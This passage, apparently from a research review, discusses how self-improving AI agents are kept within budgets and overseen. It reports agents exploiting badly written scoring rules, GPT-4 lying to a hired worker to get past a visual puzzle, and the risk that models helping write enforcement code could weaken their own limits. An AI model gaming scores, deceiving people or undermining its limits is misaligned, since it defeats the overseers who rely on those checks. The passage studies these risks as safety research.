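This limits the overspending but doesn't prevent it. Under these rules, a session that has used $9.99 can still start one more agent and finish at about $14. To keep the total near $10, the kernel would have to start an agent only when at least $4 was left. In any system that delegates, the budget has to cover what the agents may still spend as well as what they have already spent.

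The kernel also blocked a change that would have increased deliberation. The system had condensed the notes from 16 earlier runs into four pieces of advice for itself. With this advice, the agents ran more experiments and scored 0.944 instead of 0.927 on one set of tasks, with no change on another. They also cost 2.02 times as much to run, and the kernel rejects any change that raises costs by more than half. This was the only self-written change that Ganesan put through this test. It used much more computation for a slightly higher score, as the theory predicts for an agent that ignores the expense, but with a single test the gain could easily be noise. All the system's discoveries came from its original version.

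Outside enforcement also has a drawback: a spending limit at the cloud provider stopped four runs before they had produced a valid solution. The kernel did not prevent agents from exploiting badly written scoring rules while staying within their budgets. They did this four times, and in two of those cases they described the loophole in their own reports.

Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but he says he didn't search the records systematically, so this isn't a measured rate. Even if a thorough search of his 104 main runs had found nothing, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. An agent that nobody has seen break out may be unable to, or may have had no reason to try. The budget breach in *RSIGym* is also a single incident.

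An agent can get help that no computation budget covers. Dharna and colleagues recount a test of GPT-4 before its release, in which the model got past a visual puzzle by having a hired worker solve it. A cap on the model's tokens would not have counted the worker's thinking. The researchers had suggested hiring somebody, supplied the account and carried out the model's instructions by hand, though news reports treated the scheme as the model's own. The model did choose by itself to lie to the worker. The test therefore showed that the model could use a human helper, but not that it was inclined to look for one.

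### Who writes and checks the limits

An agent that cannot edit a limit may still have helped write it. Ganesan wrote his system with help from Claude, and the agents it had to keep within budget were also Claude models. Such help is now ordinary. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its products. There is no sign that a model has weakened a limit while helping to write it, but people who rely on outside enforcement need to review the enforcing code as carefully as they review the agent.

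The same paper points out that companies schedule their safety assessments around the training of new models, so a scaffold that changes between assessments goes unexamined. The agent that Srikanth and colleagues studied changed its scaffold seven times in eight days without changing its model, and such a schedule would have missed all seven changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to each round, which a new version must pass before it can make further changes. Its developers also rely on people being able to watch everything the system does, but they consider this clearly inadequate on its own if the system also retrains its model.
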